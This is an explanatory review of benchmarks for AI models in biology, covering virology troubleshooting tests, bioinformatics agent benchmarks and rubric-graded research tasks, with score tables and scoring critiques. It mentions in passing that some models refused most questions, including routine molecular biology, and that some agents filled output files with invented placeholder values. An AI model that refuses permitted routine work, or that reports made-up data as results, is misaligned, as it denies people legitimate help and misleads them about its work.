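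The scores depend partly on the grader. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models in the test, graded all the answers. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, it raised every model's score, by 5.7 points on average and by 10.6 points for its own answers. Sivakumar and colleagues report no significant differences between the graders, but the 95% intervals for these increases exclude zero for all nine models. Claude Opus 5 comes first with either grader, so its lead does not depend on grading its own answers, but its score of 59.2% could have been several points higher with a different grader.

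Sivakumar and colleagues selected difficult tasks and did not give them to human experts, so an experienced scientist might score above or below 59.2%. Each model also had to answer in one message, while a scientist asking a colleague for help would expect questions about the available equipment and reagents. A model that could ask such questions might do better, particularly where the best change depends on what the laboratory has.

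## Practical virology questions

When an experiment fails, a virologist often asks a more experienced colleague for advice. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, this usually means showing the colleague pictures of cells or gels and talking through what to try next. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in April 2025, measures whether a model could give that advice. Such advice would be useful for developing vaccines and antiviral drugs, but it could also help someone misuse a virus.

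The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the companies whose models are tested, also helped to create the test. Its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes the Forum's support for the work through the AI Safety Fund.

### What the questions cover

SecureBio wanted to test knowledge that virologists pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations rather than from textbooks. Much of this knowledge is visual, such as knowing from a photograph whether cells look healthy, and 221 of the 322 questions include an image. Sixty-eight virologists, with almost six years of research experience on average, contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. The final 322 remained after expert review and a check that non-experts could not find the answers online.

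Each question describes an experiment and what happened, then asks what went wrong or what to do next. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, describes the task as deciding which factors in a scenario matter and which to change. An invented example from outside virology shows the form. A student grows yeast overnight in a flask that nobody shook, and a photograph shows clear liquid above a pale layer. The model has to select every correct statement:

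- A. The clear liquid shows that the yeast did not grow.
- B. The yeast may have sunk to the bottom.
- C. The student should swirl the flask before measuring growth.
- D. The flask must contain bacteria.
- E. The yeast needs twice as much sugar.

The correct answer is B and C, as someone who has grown yeast would see immediately. A person who has only read that growing yeast makes the liquid cloudy might choose A.

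The test concentrates on methods with dual-use potential and others closely related to them. It leaves out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous. All the techniques it covers are standard and used every day in beneficial research, and SecureBio stresses that the test does not measure hazardousness as such. SecureBio argues that a model able to solve these problems could give equally good advice on more dangerous ones. This is plausible, since much of the practical skill is the same, but a VCT score is only indirect evidence for it.

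### The scoring rule

The test has two formats. In the open-ended format, the model writes its own answer. In the multiple-response format, which SecureBio recommends, it must select all the correct statements from a list, as in the yeast example. The version that Reflection, an AI company, used for its *Beam Model Technical Report* has four to ten statements per question. An answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one, so a model that selected B, C and E in the example would get no credit.

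This rule makes guessing almost useless. If a question has k statements and a model tosses a coin for each, its chance of getting the question right is

1 / 2ᵏ

Random guessing would correctly answer 6.25% of questions with four statements and about 0.1% of those with ten. If a test had the same number of questions at each length from four to ten statements, guessing would score about 1.8% overall, compared with 25% on an ordinary test with four options. Partial knowledge also helps less, because someone who is sure of two statements out of six has a one in 16 chance of getting the other four right by guessing.

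The same rule makes people and models look less knowledgeable than they are. Suppose every question had six statements, and a test-taker had the same, independent chance of judging each one correctly. The next table shows what share of statements the test-taker would need to get right to reach each of three published scores.

| | Questions right | Implied share of statements right |
|---|---|---|
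| Expert virologists | 22.1% | 78% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 87% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, before release | 52.0% | 90% |

By this rough estimate, the experts judged nearly four in five statements correctly, although they got fewer than one in four questions right. The model o3 scored about twice as high as the experts on questions but only nine points higher on statements. Giving credit for each statement would therefore raise everyone's scores considerably and make the gap between o3 and the experts much smaller.

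### The human baseline

About three dozen virologists took parts of the test and averaged 22.1%. SecureBio gave them questions in the areas where they considered themselves most competent, and they could use the internet. AI Frontiers points out that they had not written or reviewed the questions they answered.

In April 2025, o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. When SecureBio compared o3 with the virologists on the same questions, the model beat 94% of them, or all but about two of the three dozen. The gap between o3's overall score and the virologists' average of 22.1% probably understates the model's advantage in breadth, because a virologist would presumably do worse on questions from other people's specialities.

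The percentages of experts that models beat are less precise than they look. If a virologist answered 20 questions and had a 22% chance of getting each one right, the sampling error on their score would be about 18 points either way. Some experts would score unusually high or low by luck, which changes how many a model beats. The experts' average score is more reliable.

o3 was not the first model to do well. SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median expert, 14 months before the test was published and before companies introduced models trained to reason at length. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that the best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled over about three years. Virologists themselves were slower to take an interest. SecureBio asked some of its participants whether a model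 this good at VCT problems would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains, but none of them was using language models at work.

### Scores since 2025

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5 before its release, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The model scored 52.0% on the VCT, the highest score SecureBio had recorded at the time. It also beat every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio gives a margin of error of 0.3 points, which presumably reflects variation between repeated runs. The error from having only 322 questions is much larger, about 5.5 points either way.

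Other sources report higher scores. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and 65.5% for Grok 4.5, both without the safeguards that users would encounter. In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists. Reflection tested 13 open models, which anyone can download, on the text-only questions. The table lists some of the scores.

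| Model | Questions | Score | Experts beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | All 322 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All 322 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | All 322 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | All 322 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 107 text-only, revised test | 56.4% | Not given |
| Inkling | 107 text-only, revised test | 55.5% | Not given |
| Beam | 107 text-only, revised test | 52% | Not given |
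| Grok 4.5 | Not stated | 65.5% | Not given |
| Grok 4.6 | Not stated | 67.4% | Not given |

The revised test, VCT-V2, dates from July 2026 and has 279 questions instead of the original 322, which is why some sources give the lower number. It has 107 text-only questions, up from 101, so the revision must have added text-only questions or removed images from others, in addition to dropping some questions. Experts averaged 21.1% on the text-only part, less than half of GLM-5.2's score. GLM-5.2's lead over Beam is about five questions.

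Grok 4.6's score is 15 points higher than GPT-5.5's, but the two may not be comparable because xAI doesn't state which version of the test it used or whether it gave partial credit. As the estimate above shows, credit for individual statements could raise a score by far more than 15 points. The two Grok scores are easier to compare with each other, and they differ by only two points. SecureBio's public dashboard is a better source for comparisons because SecureBio runs all the models under identical settings. The dashboard covers models from nine companies and also combines their results into an index.

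Developers also differ in what they conclude from a high score. xAI uses the VCT as one of its safety tests and reports that Grok 4.6 is below its thresholds for dual-use knowledge. It concludes that the model would give limited practical help to someone already trained. Yet the model's score of 67.4% is three times the experts' average. AI Frontiers objected in 2025 that some companies were setting their thresholds so high that a real virologist would count as harmless. The objection is reasonable, since a trained virologist has skills that could do damage. But a company could reply that the model can only advise on the work, not carry it out as a virologist can.

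### What it means to beat the experts

Each VCT answer key records how a few virologists agreed a problem should be solved. Many questions come from the question writers' own experiments, so a writer may know what actually fixed the problem, but other experts still had to accept that answer. Strictly speaking, a model that "outperforms experts" agrees with a small group of virologists more often than another virologist does.

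SecureBio's explanation is that models are good at identifying a field's consensus. A virologist knows a few methods well from personal experience, while a model has learned from papers, online forums and patents by thousands of people. Individual mistakes and habits tend to cancel out when so many sources are combined, an effect often called the wisdom of the crowd.

A simple calculation shows that this could account for a gap of the size SecureBio found. Take experts who each judge 78% of statements correctly, as in the estimate above, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently. If three of them vote on every statement, the majority will be right with probability

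0.78³ + 3 × 0.78² × 0.22 ≈ 0.88

On questions with six statements, the panel of three would get about 45% completely right, close to o3's score. A panel of five would get about 63%. Real experts share some misconceptions, so their panels would gain less from voting, but the calculation shows that a model can beat nearly every individual expert without knowing anything the profession as a whole doesn't.

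The experts may also have scored low because some of the answer keys are idiosyncratic or wrong. Laboratories differ in their equipment, cells and habits, so a virologist could lose the mark for advice that works well in her own lab. Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group while it built the VCT, writes in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree with each other, even on topics they think are uncontroversial. This is a reason to be cautious about any answer key that rests on the agreement of a few people.

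The scoring rule magnifies the effect of such errors. If 5% of the statements had the wrong label, about 26% of six-statement questions would contain at least one. A virologist who judged every statement correctly would be marked wrong on all of those questions and score about 74%. Nobody has shown that the VCT has an error rate like this, but even a much lower one would matter now that some reported scores are above 60%. As scores rise, questions with faulty keys would make up a growing share of those that models still get wrong.

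Errors in the answer key don't easily explain why models score higher than people, though. Random errors should lower models' and experts' scores equally. Errors could favour models if the question writers relied on standard published advice, which models know well, while the experts taking the test relied on what had worked for them. The wording of the statements could also contain clues to the answers, for example if cautious statements are more often correct. Repeating the options-only experiment that O'Brien and colleagues ran on WMDP-Bio would show how much of the models' lead on the VCT comes from such clues.

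SecureBio's reading therefore seems to explain the lead better, while doubtful answer keys may explain part of the experts' low average. Both can be true, since a model could reflect the field's consensus and that consensus could sometimes be wrong.

SecureBio has also seen a few questions on which models consistently give a different answer from the answer key. When models from several companies do this, the key may well be wrong. But these models learn from much of the same text, so they could also share a mistake, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. It would help to ask new virologists to choose between the two answers without telling them which came from a model. That would still replace one consensus with another, though, while running the experiment would settle many of the disputes.

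Donoughe argues that once models do better than the best scientists, experts can no longer supply the correct answers, and a benchmark built from expert knowledge can't measure further improvement. He suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments and checking their predictions against those results. He notes that this method can't be used to judge a new theory or research direction, whose value may not become clear for years.

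### Whether a non-expert could use the answers

A VCT question clearly describes the experiment in technical language, often with a good photograph. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that people often treat scores on such expert-written questions as predictions of how useful a model would be to novices, who may not know which details to mention. Like BenchBench-Protocol, the test is limited to a single exchange, as Cai notes, so a model can't ask for missing details.

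SecureBio accepts that asking a detailed question takes some expertise. But it argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring beginners to the point where they need expert advice, and that the VCT covers exactly the problems that virologists think people would fail to solve without that advice.

One result suggests that people using a language model can score well below what the model scores alone. According to Hindustan Times, a study by the research division of the data company Scale AI found that biology novices who took the test with the help of language models scored 28%. This is slightly above the experts' 22% but about half of what the latest models score by themselves. The novices may have used older models, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, they were given the questions and did not have to work out what to ask.

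### SecureBio's other question sets

SecureBio has built two text-only tests modeled on the VCT. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) focuses more closely than the VCT on hazardous pathogens. Its 100 questions cover laboratory work on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse, including some influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers some of the general biology that the VCT leaves out. It has 200 questions on methods that nearly every molecular biology laboratory needs, such as cutting DNA with restriction enzymes or detecting a protein with a western blot. Both tests use the VCT's multiple-response format and strict scoring rule.

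World-Class Biology (WCB) instead tests rare specialist knowledge, with 96 open-response questions that graders score using a rubric. The next table gives GPT-5.5's scores from SecureBio's pre-release test and the range for the 13 open models in the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

| Test | Human reference | GPT-5.5, before release | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT | Median below 31% | 64.7% | 48.3% to 61% |
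| MBCT | Median below 33% | 56.2% | 43.2% to 59.3% |
| WCB | Mean below 14% | 53.2% | Up to 47.9% |

Every open model beat the human reference on the HPCT and the MBCT. Beam scored 61% on the HPCT and 48.5% on the MBCT, although the human references for the two tests are almost the same. These scores give no sign that models are weaker on the more sensitive subject, dangerous pathogens, than on ordinary laboratory work. But they don't establish that Beam knows more about pathogens, because different experts took the two tests and the questions may differ in length and difficulty.

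Refusals complicate comparisons on these tests more than on the VCT. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the HPCT questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but Opus 4 answered fewer than ten, and those may not have been typical. Opus 4 also refused more than half of the MBCT, which covers methods that students learn early in their training. Readers need the scores with and without refusals, as well as the refusal rate, just as they need both accuracy and precision on LAB-Bench.

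The "Biosecurity VCT" in xAI's model card, on which Grok 4.6 scored 47.8%, is an internal xAI question set that can be confused with the VCT because of its name. It mixes questions the model should answer with questions it should refuse, so its scores are not comparable with those on the VCT or the HPCT.

*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes the HPCT, the MBCT and WCB as non-public. Outsiders can learn the subjects, the number of questions and many of the scores, but they can't read the questions or check the answer keys. The human reference scores are also vague. The published figures for the HPCT and the MBCT are only upper limits on the experts' median, and the experts answered different subsets of questions according to their fields. One expert who took WCB answered only two questions. Secrecy is easy to justify for a test about dangerous pathogens, but it means that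 the doubts about the VCT's answer keys apply here too, and only SecureBio and the organisations it shares the questions with can investigate them.

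## Analysing biological data with code

Questions about failed experiments describe the result, but data analysis tasks require the model to work it out. The model receives data files and an environment where it can run code, usually in Python or R. It has to choose an analysis, run it, notice anything wrong with the data and report a number or a table. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) points out that bad software often crashes, but a flawed biological analysis can misdirect experiments for months before anyone notices.

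### How a plausible wrong number arises

Suppose a laboratory deletes gene A from yeast to see how this affects gene B. It grows four cultures of the ordinary strain and four of the deletion strain, then counts the RNA copies of gene B in each, because cells make more RNA from a more active gene. Someone accidentally swaps the labels on one tube from each group.

| Strain | Counts with correct labels | Mean | Counts with swapped labels | Mean |
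|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90, 100, 110, 100 | 100 | 90, 100, 110, 400 | 175 |
| Deletion | 380, 400, 420, 400 | 400 | 380, 400, 420, 100 | 325 |

Gene B is actually four times as active in the deletion strain, but an agent that trusts the labels gets 325/175, or about 1.9. Its code runs without an error message, and the result is believable. If the laboratory follows up only genes whose activity at least doubles, it will drop gene B.

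An agent can detect the swapped labels by checking gene A. The deletion strain can't make RNA from this gene, yet one culture labelled as the deletion strain has plenty of it, and one labelled as ordinary has none. The agent can then switch the two labels back or leave both cultures out, and it gets 4.0 either way.

A grader that accepts any answer within 10% of 4 correctly passes both repairs and rejects 1.9. But it also passes an agent that misses the swap and compares medians instead of means, because that agent gets 390/105, or about 3.7. Grading against a numerical key can therefore accept careless work as well as reject sound work.

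### BixBench and its faulty questions

FutureHouse released BixBench in March 2025. The team collected 53 finished analyses from bioinformatics experts, each with a hypothesis, the input data and the analyst's code (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing BixBench*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted questions about each analysis, and analysts approved, edited or rejected them. This produced 296 questions, which an agent answers in its own words after working with the data.

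Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17% and GPT-4o 9%. In a multiple-choice version with no option to decline, both scored only slightly above chance, about the same as when they answered without analysing the data.

By February 2026, scores on the full benchmark ranged from 38% to 52%. Phylo, which sells an AI agent for biologists, examined the remaining failures. Some were real misunderstandings, such as mixing genes whose activity had risen with genes whose activity had fallen. Other questions left out information the agent needed, such as whether "benign" gene variants included "likely benign" ones. Some answer keys were wrong, including one based on a program that needs raw counts but was given adjusted data.

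Phylo and several experts then removed some faulty questions and corrected others to produce a 50-question set, BixBench-Verified-50. The same agents scored much higher on it.

| Agent | Full BixBench | BixBench-Verified-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Phylo's Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% |

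By a rough calculation, about two in five questions were faulty. This assumes that every agent fails all the faulty questions and does as well on the rest as on the verified set. The share of sound questions is then an agent's score on the full set divided by its score on the verified set, which comes to 59%, 54%, 60% and 63% for the four agents. The 50 verified questions may be easier than average, in which case the true share of faulty questions is lower. Phylo's agent came first on both sets, and Phylo's staff helped decide which questions were fair, but they published their changes for others to check.

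The faults also made differences between agents look smaller. Biomni Lab leads GPT-5.2 by 14 points on the full set and by 27 on the verified set.

Scores have since risen further. The DeepAutonomy Team's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) gives 82.4% for its own system on a 205-question version of BixBench. The report contains two different sets of averages for its LABBench2 results, so its numbers need some caution, but Liu and colleagues at OpenAI also describe BixBench as mostly saturated. Rodriques and colleagues had written that saturation would signify a major breakthrough. Saturation came within about 18 months, while agents were still failing much of the longer work in BixBench3.

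### Whole studies in BixBench3

Koch and colleagues at Edison Scientific built BixBench3 (August 2026) from 20 papers with public raw data and at least four published result files. Sixteen of the tasks involve measurements of gene activity. For each task, the agent receives 7 to 241 GB of raw data, a research objective, the methods to use and a list of files to produce. The files often build on each other. For example, an agent might count the RNA from each gene, then find the genes whose RNA levels differ between two groups, then identify the biological processes those genes are involved in. The agent can download software and reference data, but a language model reviews its other web requests and blocks access to the original paper.

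To compare a table of gene activity with the published one, the grading program calculates

score = F1(rows) × F1(columns) × CCC

F1 is high only if the agent's table has nearly all the published genes or samples and few extra ones. CCC, Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, measures how well the numbers agree:

CCC = 2sₓᵧ / (sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here sₓᵧ is the covariance of the published and new values, sₓ² and sᵧ² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. If every new value were twice the published one, an ordinary correlation would be 1, but CCC would be at most 0.8, and it would be 0.67 if the published values had a mean equal to their standard deviation. A correct pattern on a different scale can therefore fail, although the program first takes logarithms of some tables, which usually reduces the penalty.

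A file passes if it scores at least 0.8, and a task's score is the share of its files that pass. Koch and colleagues set the 0.8 threshold by asking experts to rate 25 files from one model, GLM 5.2. The files that the experts judged mostly accurate or better scored 0.80 on average. Some of those files probably scored below the threshold and would fail, so the benchmark may understate how often agents reach the right biological conclusion.

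GPT-5.6 Sol led at launch with 0.48. The table shows selected results from Koch and colleagues' leaderboard in October 2026.

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.523 | $59.27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.515 | $65.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.502 | $42.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.492 | $44.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | $33.88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.470 | $13.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.369 | $1.18 |

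With only 20 tasks, the differences in score among the top models could be due to chance. Their costs differ much more clearly: GPT-6 Sol scores within about five points of the leader for less than a quarter of the price. Small errors can also move a model several places in the ranking. Without the three tasks affected by its formatting errors, Claude Opus 5 would have scored 0.455, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.458.

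Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors build up over a long analysis, but their results only partly fit this. Agents passed 30% of the files one step from the raw data, 44% of those two steps away and 24% of those further away. If errors simply accumulated, the first step would have the highest score. Perhaps it scored lower than the second because a large table of counts can differ from the original in more ways than a later list of the genes that changed.

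The amount of data made a bigger difference, with an average score of 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 GB and at least 0.34 on smaller ones. Each agent had a machine with 128 GB of memory and a limit of 24 hours, so part of the difficulty was managing computing resources rather than understanding the biology. In low-scoring attempts, agents often stopped too early or kept repeating a failed command. Some agents filled files with invented placeholder values, which could do more harm in a laboratory than a missing file.

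### Choosing the method in GeneBench

OpenAI's GeneBench, from April 2026, tests how well models choose a method, which BixBench3 does not. Each of its 103 problems consists of messy data, a short description and a quantity to estimate. An agent faces between 3 and 13 decision points per problem, with a median of six (Li and Ho, 2026). At each one, a plausible wrong choice changes the answer. GeneBench-Pro followed in June with 129 problems, many of them harder.

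All the data in *GeneBench-Pro* are simulated. Li and Ho (2026) argue that real data often allow a sound choice that the question writer never considered, and that every extra step adds another chance of this. For example, if 10% of sound analysts differ from the answer key at each step, 47% will fail a six-step problem and 75% will fail a 13-step one. A benchmark with longer problems would then look harder even if the analysts' work were just as good.

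With simulated data, the makers know what caused every pattern. They use the estimate a correct analysis would get from the data as the answer key, rather than the value they put into the simulation, because random variation can make the two differ. They also run plausible wrong analyses to check that the results fall clearly outside the accepted range. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) says this is meant to stop agents from passing despite fundamental errors, as the agent that used medians did in the yeast example.

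One problem is about a fictional inherited disease that a child can have only if both parents carry it. One parent has tested negative, but the test misses some carriers. The correct calculation is roughly

0.0396 × 0.28 × ¼ ≈ 0.0028

The first number is the chance that the tested parent is a carrier despite a negative test, the second is the share of carriers among possible partners, and ¼ is the chance that a child of two carriers has the disease. The test misses more carriers in one ancestry group than in others, so an agent that pools all the groups will get the first number wrong. The second number should describe everyone on the list of partners, but only some of them took the test. An agent that averages over only the tested partners gets a plausible figure that doesn't describe the whole list.

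| Model | GeneBench | GeneBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not given | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 28.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at 46% of the GeneBench-Pro problems and solved another 30% at least half the time. Li and Ho found that models often noticed a warning sign but carried on as if they hadn't. In the yeast example, a model making this mistake would mention the unexpected RNA from gene A but still report 1.9. Stronger models differed from weaker ones more in whether they changed the analysis than in what they noticed.

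Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, while a model's attempt costs a few dollars. But because the pass rate is below a third, an expert has to check the answers, which may take much of the time saved. OpenAI expects models could saturate the benchmark by the end of 2026.

### Choosing the experiment in SciGym

In GeneBench, the agent has to work with the data it receives, but a scientist who can't explain a result can run another experiment. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS paper, introduces SciGym, which tests this ability. Its "dry lab" uses mathematical models of biological systems to simulate experiments. According to Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench*, the agent designs experiments, studies the results and tries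 to uncover the hidden mechanism.

Suppose adding substance A to a cell always raises the level of substance C. A might act on C directly or through a third substance, B. Repeating the experiment won't show which, but removing B and adding A again will. A fixed data set can't test whether a model is able to choose that second experiment.

Duan and colleagues released SciGym with 350 systems and tested six models on 137 small ones. More capable models did better, but all of them did much worse as the systems became more complex. SciGym tests how well models decide what data to collect, which complements GeneBench's test of how well they deal with flawed data. Both benchmarks use simulations, so the correct answers are known, but the data contain only the surprises that someone built in.

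### Pathogen data and protein design

LatchBio has built two benchmarks for data analysis in biosecurity. BioSecBench-Surveillance has 100 tasks based on the sequencing that public health laboratories use to track infections, for example in wastewater. The tasks include identifying the organisms in a sample and looking for antibiotic resistance. Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues report in *BioSecBench-Surveillance* that the best of 16 combinations of model and harness scored 50.2%.

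The agents nearly always chose suitable programs but often used them with the wrong reference data or thresholds. They scored lowest, averaging 20%, when they had to spot something unusual without knowing what to look for. Bhasin and colleagues removed identifying details from the files because agents could sometimes recognize an organism from a file name and give the expected answer without analysing anything.

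BioSecBench-Function has 111 tasks on working out what a biological molecule does from published measurements. Wang, Xu and colleagues write that they based the tasks on mistakes they had seen agents make, so the benchmark is deliberately hard. Claude Opus 5 scores highest, at 50.3%, when refusals are excluded. When refusals count as failures, its score drops to 42.3% and Grok 4.6 leads with 44.1%. LatchBio tests refusals separately in BioSecBench-Refusal.

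In one task, two kinds of test give conflicting results on whether an antibody still works, and the correct decision is to wait for another experiment. Claude Opus 5 rejected the antibody in all eight attempts, although it often named the missing experiment. Li and Ho found the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weakest models overall, chose to wait in five of six attempts.

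SecureBio's ABLE tests protein design, unlike its ABC-Bench, which covers DNA design and assembly. In ABLE, the agent uses specialised software to retrieve a protein's structure, generate new sequences and check the designs. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results on every task it attempted but refused the highest-level planning steps. The results are therefore better evidence that the model can use the tools than that it can plan a design project.

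### When more than one analysis is valid

Grading against a single number is fair only if every sound analysis gives roughly the same number. Benchmark developers try to ensure this in different ways, each with a drawback.

| Benchmark | What the makers do | What this leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| BixBench | Have analysts review the questions | Some questions allow several readings |
| BixBench3 | Prescribe the method | Agents don't choose the method |
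| GeneBench and GeneBench-Pro | Simulate the data and test rival analyses | The makers may overlook a valid rival |
| SciGym | Simulate systems with a known mechanism | Real systems may not behave like the simulation |
| Both LatchBio benchmarks | Accept a range of values and leave out tasks without a single answer | Open-ended judgement goes untested |

The corrected version of BixBench still has flawed questions. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* attributes most of its agent's remaining errors on BixBench-Verified-50 to ambiguous wording, and the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* finds questions that should accept a range of values or more than one answer. Both companies would benefit from blaming the questions, but Mirror Physics reports that its agent answered three of them correctly when they were worded more clearly, which supports its explanation.

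Simulated data don't fully solve the problem either. In April, Li and Ho wrote that their tests of rival analyses had confirmed a single defensible answer for every GeneBench problem. By June they had withdrawn three of the 103 problems because of fatal faults and redesigned 54, partly to make them harder. Outside experts who reviewed problems for GeneBench-Pro found more faults. One found that a sound way of handling uncertainty about people's ancestry would be marked wrong, and Li and Ho changed the grading to accept it. Another found that one problem's answer key came from a faulty version of the method it was supposed to use. Makers can only test the rival analyses they think of, and 47 of GeneBench-Pro's 129 problems had no outside review.

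A task in BioSecBench-Function shows how hard it can be to distinguish reasoning errors from defensible scientific choices. The task provides two equally valid measurements of each protein part's stability, and the correct answer is their average. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 used the lower value and invented a rule to justify it. Wang and colleagues rightly call this a reasoning error, but a cautious scientist might choose the lower value for a good reason and would also fail.

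The problem is smaller when the answer describes the specimen rather than the analysis. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for microscope images, makes this point about cell outlines, which graders can compare with a common reference whatever software produced them. The number of cells in an image doesn't depend on how they are counted, but the statistical significance of a change in gene activity has no meaning apart from the method used to calculate it. Question writers should therefore ask about properties of the specimen where possible.

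In BiomniBench, Phylo's alternative, graders use expert rubrics to assess the whole analysis, so a sound but unexpected method can earn credit. For benchmarks with a numerical answer key, the makers could ask several experienced analysts to solve the same tasks independently. If sound analyses matched the key on only 80% of the tasks, a score near 80% would be as good as expert work, and a higher score might only mean that a model had learned the question writers' habits.

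## Research decisions graded by rubric

Once an analysis has produced a number, a scientist still has to decide what to do next. Suppose a drug shrinks tumours in mice but damages the liver at a slightly higher dose. One experienced researcher might drop the drug, while another might test a related molecule, and both could have good reasons. An answer key couldn't list every sensible decision, but experts can often agree on what a good answer should take into account, such as the narrow gap between the effective dose and the harmful one. A rubric gives points for each of these considerations.

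### A review that finds every error and still fails

In one LifeSciBench task, the model must review a study of liver disease. The study measured chemical tags on DNA from the livers of 80 patients and 40 healthy people, then applied GrimAge, a formula that estimates biological age from such tags. The patients' average estimated age was higher, which the researchers took as evidence that the patients' livers were ageing faster. The table simplifies the rubric that Liu and colleagues at OpenAI published for this task and adds the points that an invented answer would receive.

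| Point the answer should make | Available | Earned |
|---|---|---|
| A higher average GrimAge does not show faster ageing | 5 | 5 |
| The estimate has to be compared with each person's actual age | 5 | 5 |
| GrimAge was developed for blood, not liver | 4 | 4 |
| The names of the measuring probes need converting first | 4 | 4 |
| The quality filter does not suit this type of data | 4 | 4 |
| A method called pOOBAH should replace the filter | 10 | 0 |
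| The correction for batches must account for who is ill | 5 | 5 |
| The correction needs a different form of the data | 5 | 5 |
| Probes of two different designs are not directly comparable | 7 | 7 |
| The researchers must look up the design of each probe pair | 12 | 0 |
| Averaging probes of different designs distorts the result | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 68 | 46 |

The pass mark is 70%, or 47.6 points. The invented answer gets 68% and fails, although it identifies everything wrong with the study. All 22 points it lost were for leaving out two specific remedies, though the question was only whether the methods are valid. The answer would have been very useful to someone deciding whether to trust the study.

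A rubric can also pass a plan that would not work. Another task, graded out of 100 points, is to design primers that join three pieces of DNA by Golden Gate assembly. An answer that left the enzyme's recognition sequence out of one primer would lose at most nine points and pass easily, even though the enzyme would not cut that end of the piece and the plasmid could not form. Benchling's simulator would reject such a plan. Rubric writers could prevent this by failing any answer that misses an essential criterion, whatever its total score.

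### How OpenAI built LifeSciBench

OpenAI released LifeSciBench in June 2026. To decide what its 750 tasks should cover, the team asked practising scientists what work they did most often and sorted the answers into seven workflows:

- handling evidence, for example from papers or regulatory documents
- analysing data
- designing and optimising molecules or experiments
- reasoning about mechanisms and hypotheses
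- validation and operations, which includes troubleshooting and quality control
- translation, which means connecting laboratory results to the treatment of patients
- communicating findings

The tasks cover seven domains: genomics, medicinal chemistry, protein and structural biology, molecular and cell biology, assays and screening, computational biology, and clinical science.

The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks and rubrics all had a doctorate and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Their rubrics have 25 criteria on average, each meant to cover a single claim, calculation or decision. Every task went through at least two rounds of expert review, and its answer had to be verifiable or have the support of at least 90% of the experts consulted. This rule makes the grading fairer, but it also removes the questions experts disagree on most, and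 such questions are common in real research.

Another 453 experts then rated the tasks, and 98.3% agreed that they were realistic. The share who strongly agreed is 86.8% in the paper but 90.4% in OpenAI's announcement. These experts did not attempt the tasks, so there is no human baseline.

### What the five models could do

Each model had internet access and gave a single reply to each task. The normalised score is the average share of rubric points earned, and the pass rate is the share of tasks on which the model earned at least 70% of the points.

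| Model | Normalised score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind's lead is not surprising because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, the company designed the benchmark to measure and improve that model. All five models failed every attempt at 171 of the tasks (22.8%).

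Many failures were partial. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time. Some of these answers may have been useful, like the review of the liver study, while others may have missed something essential. We can't tell from the totals how many were of each kind.

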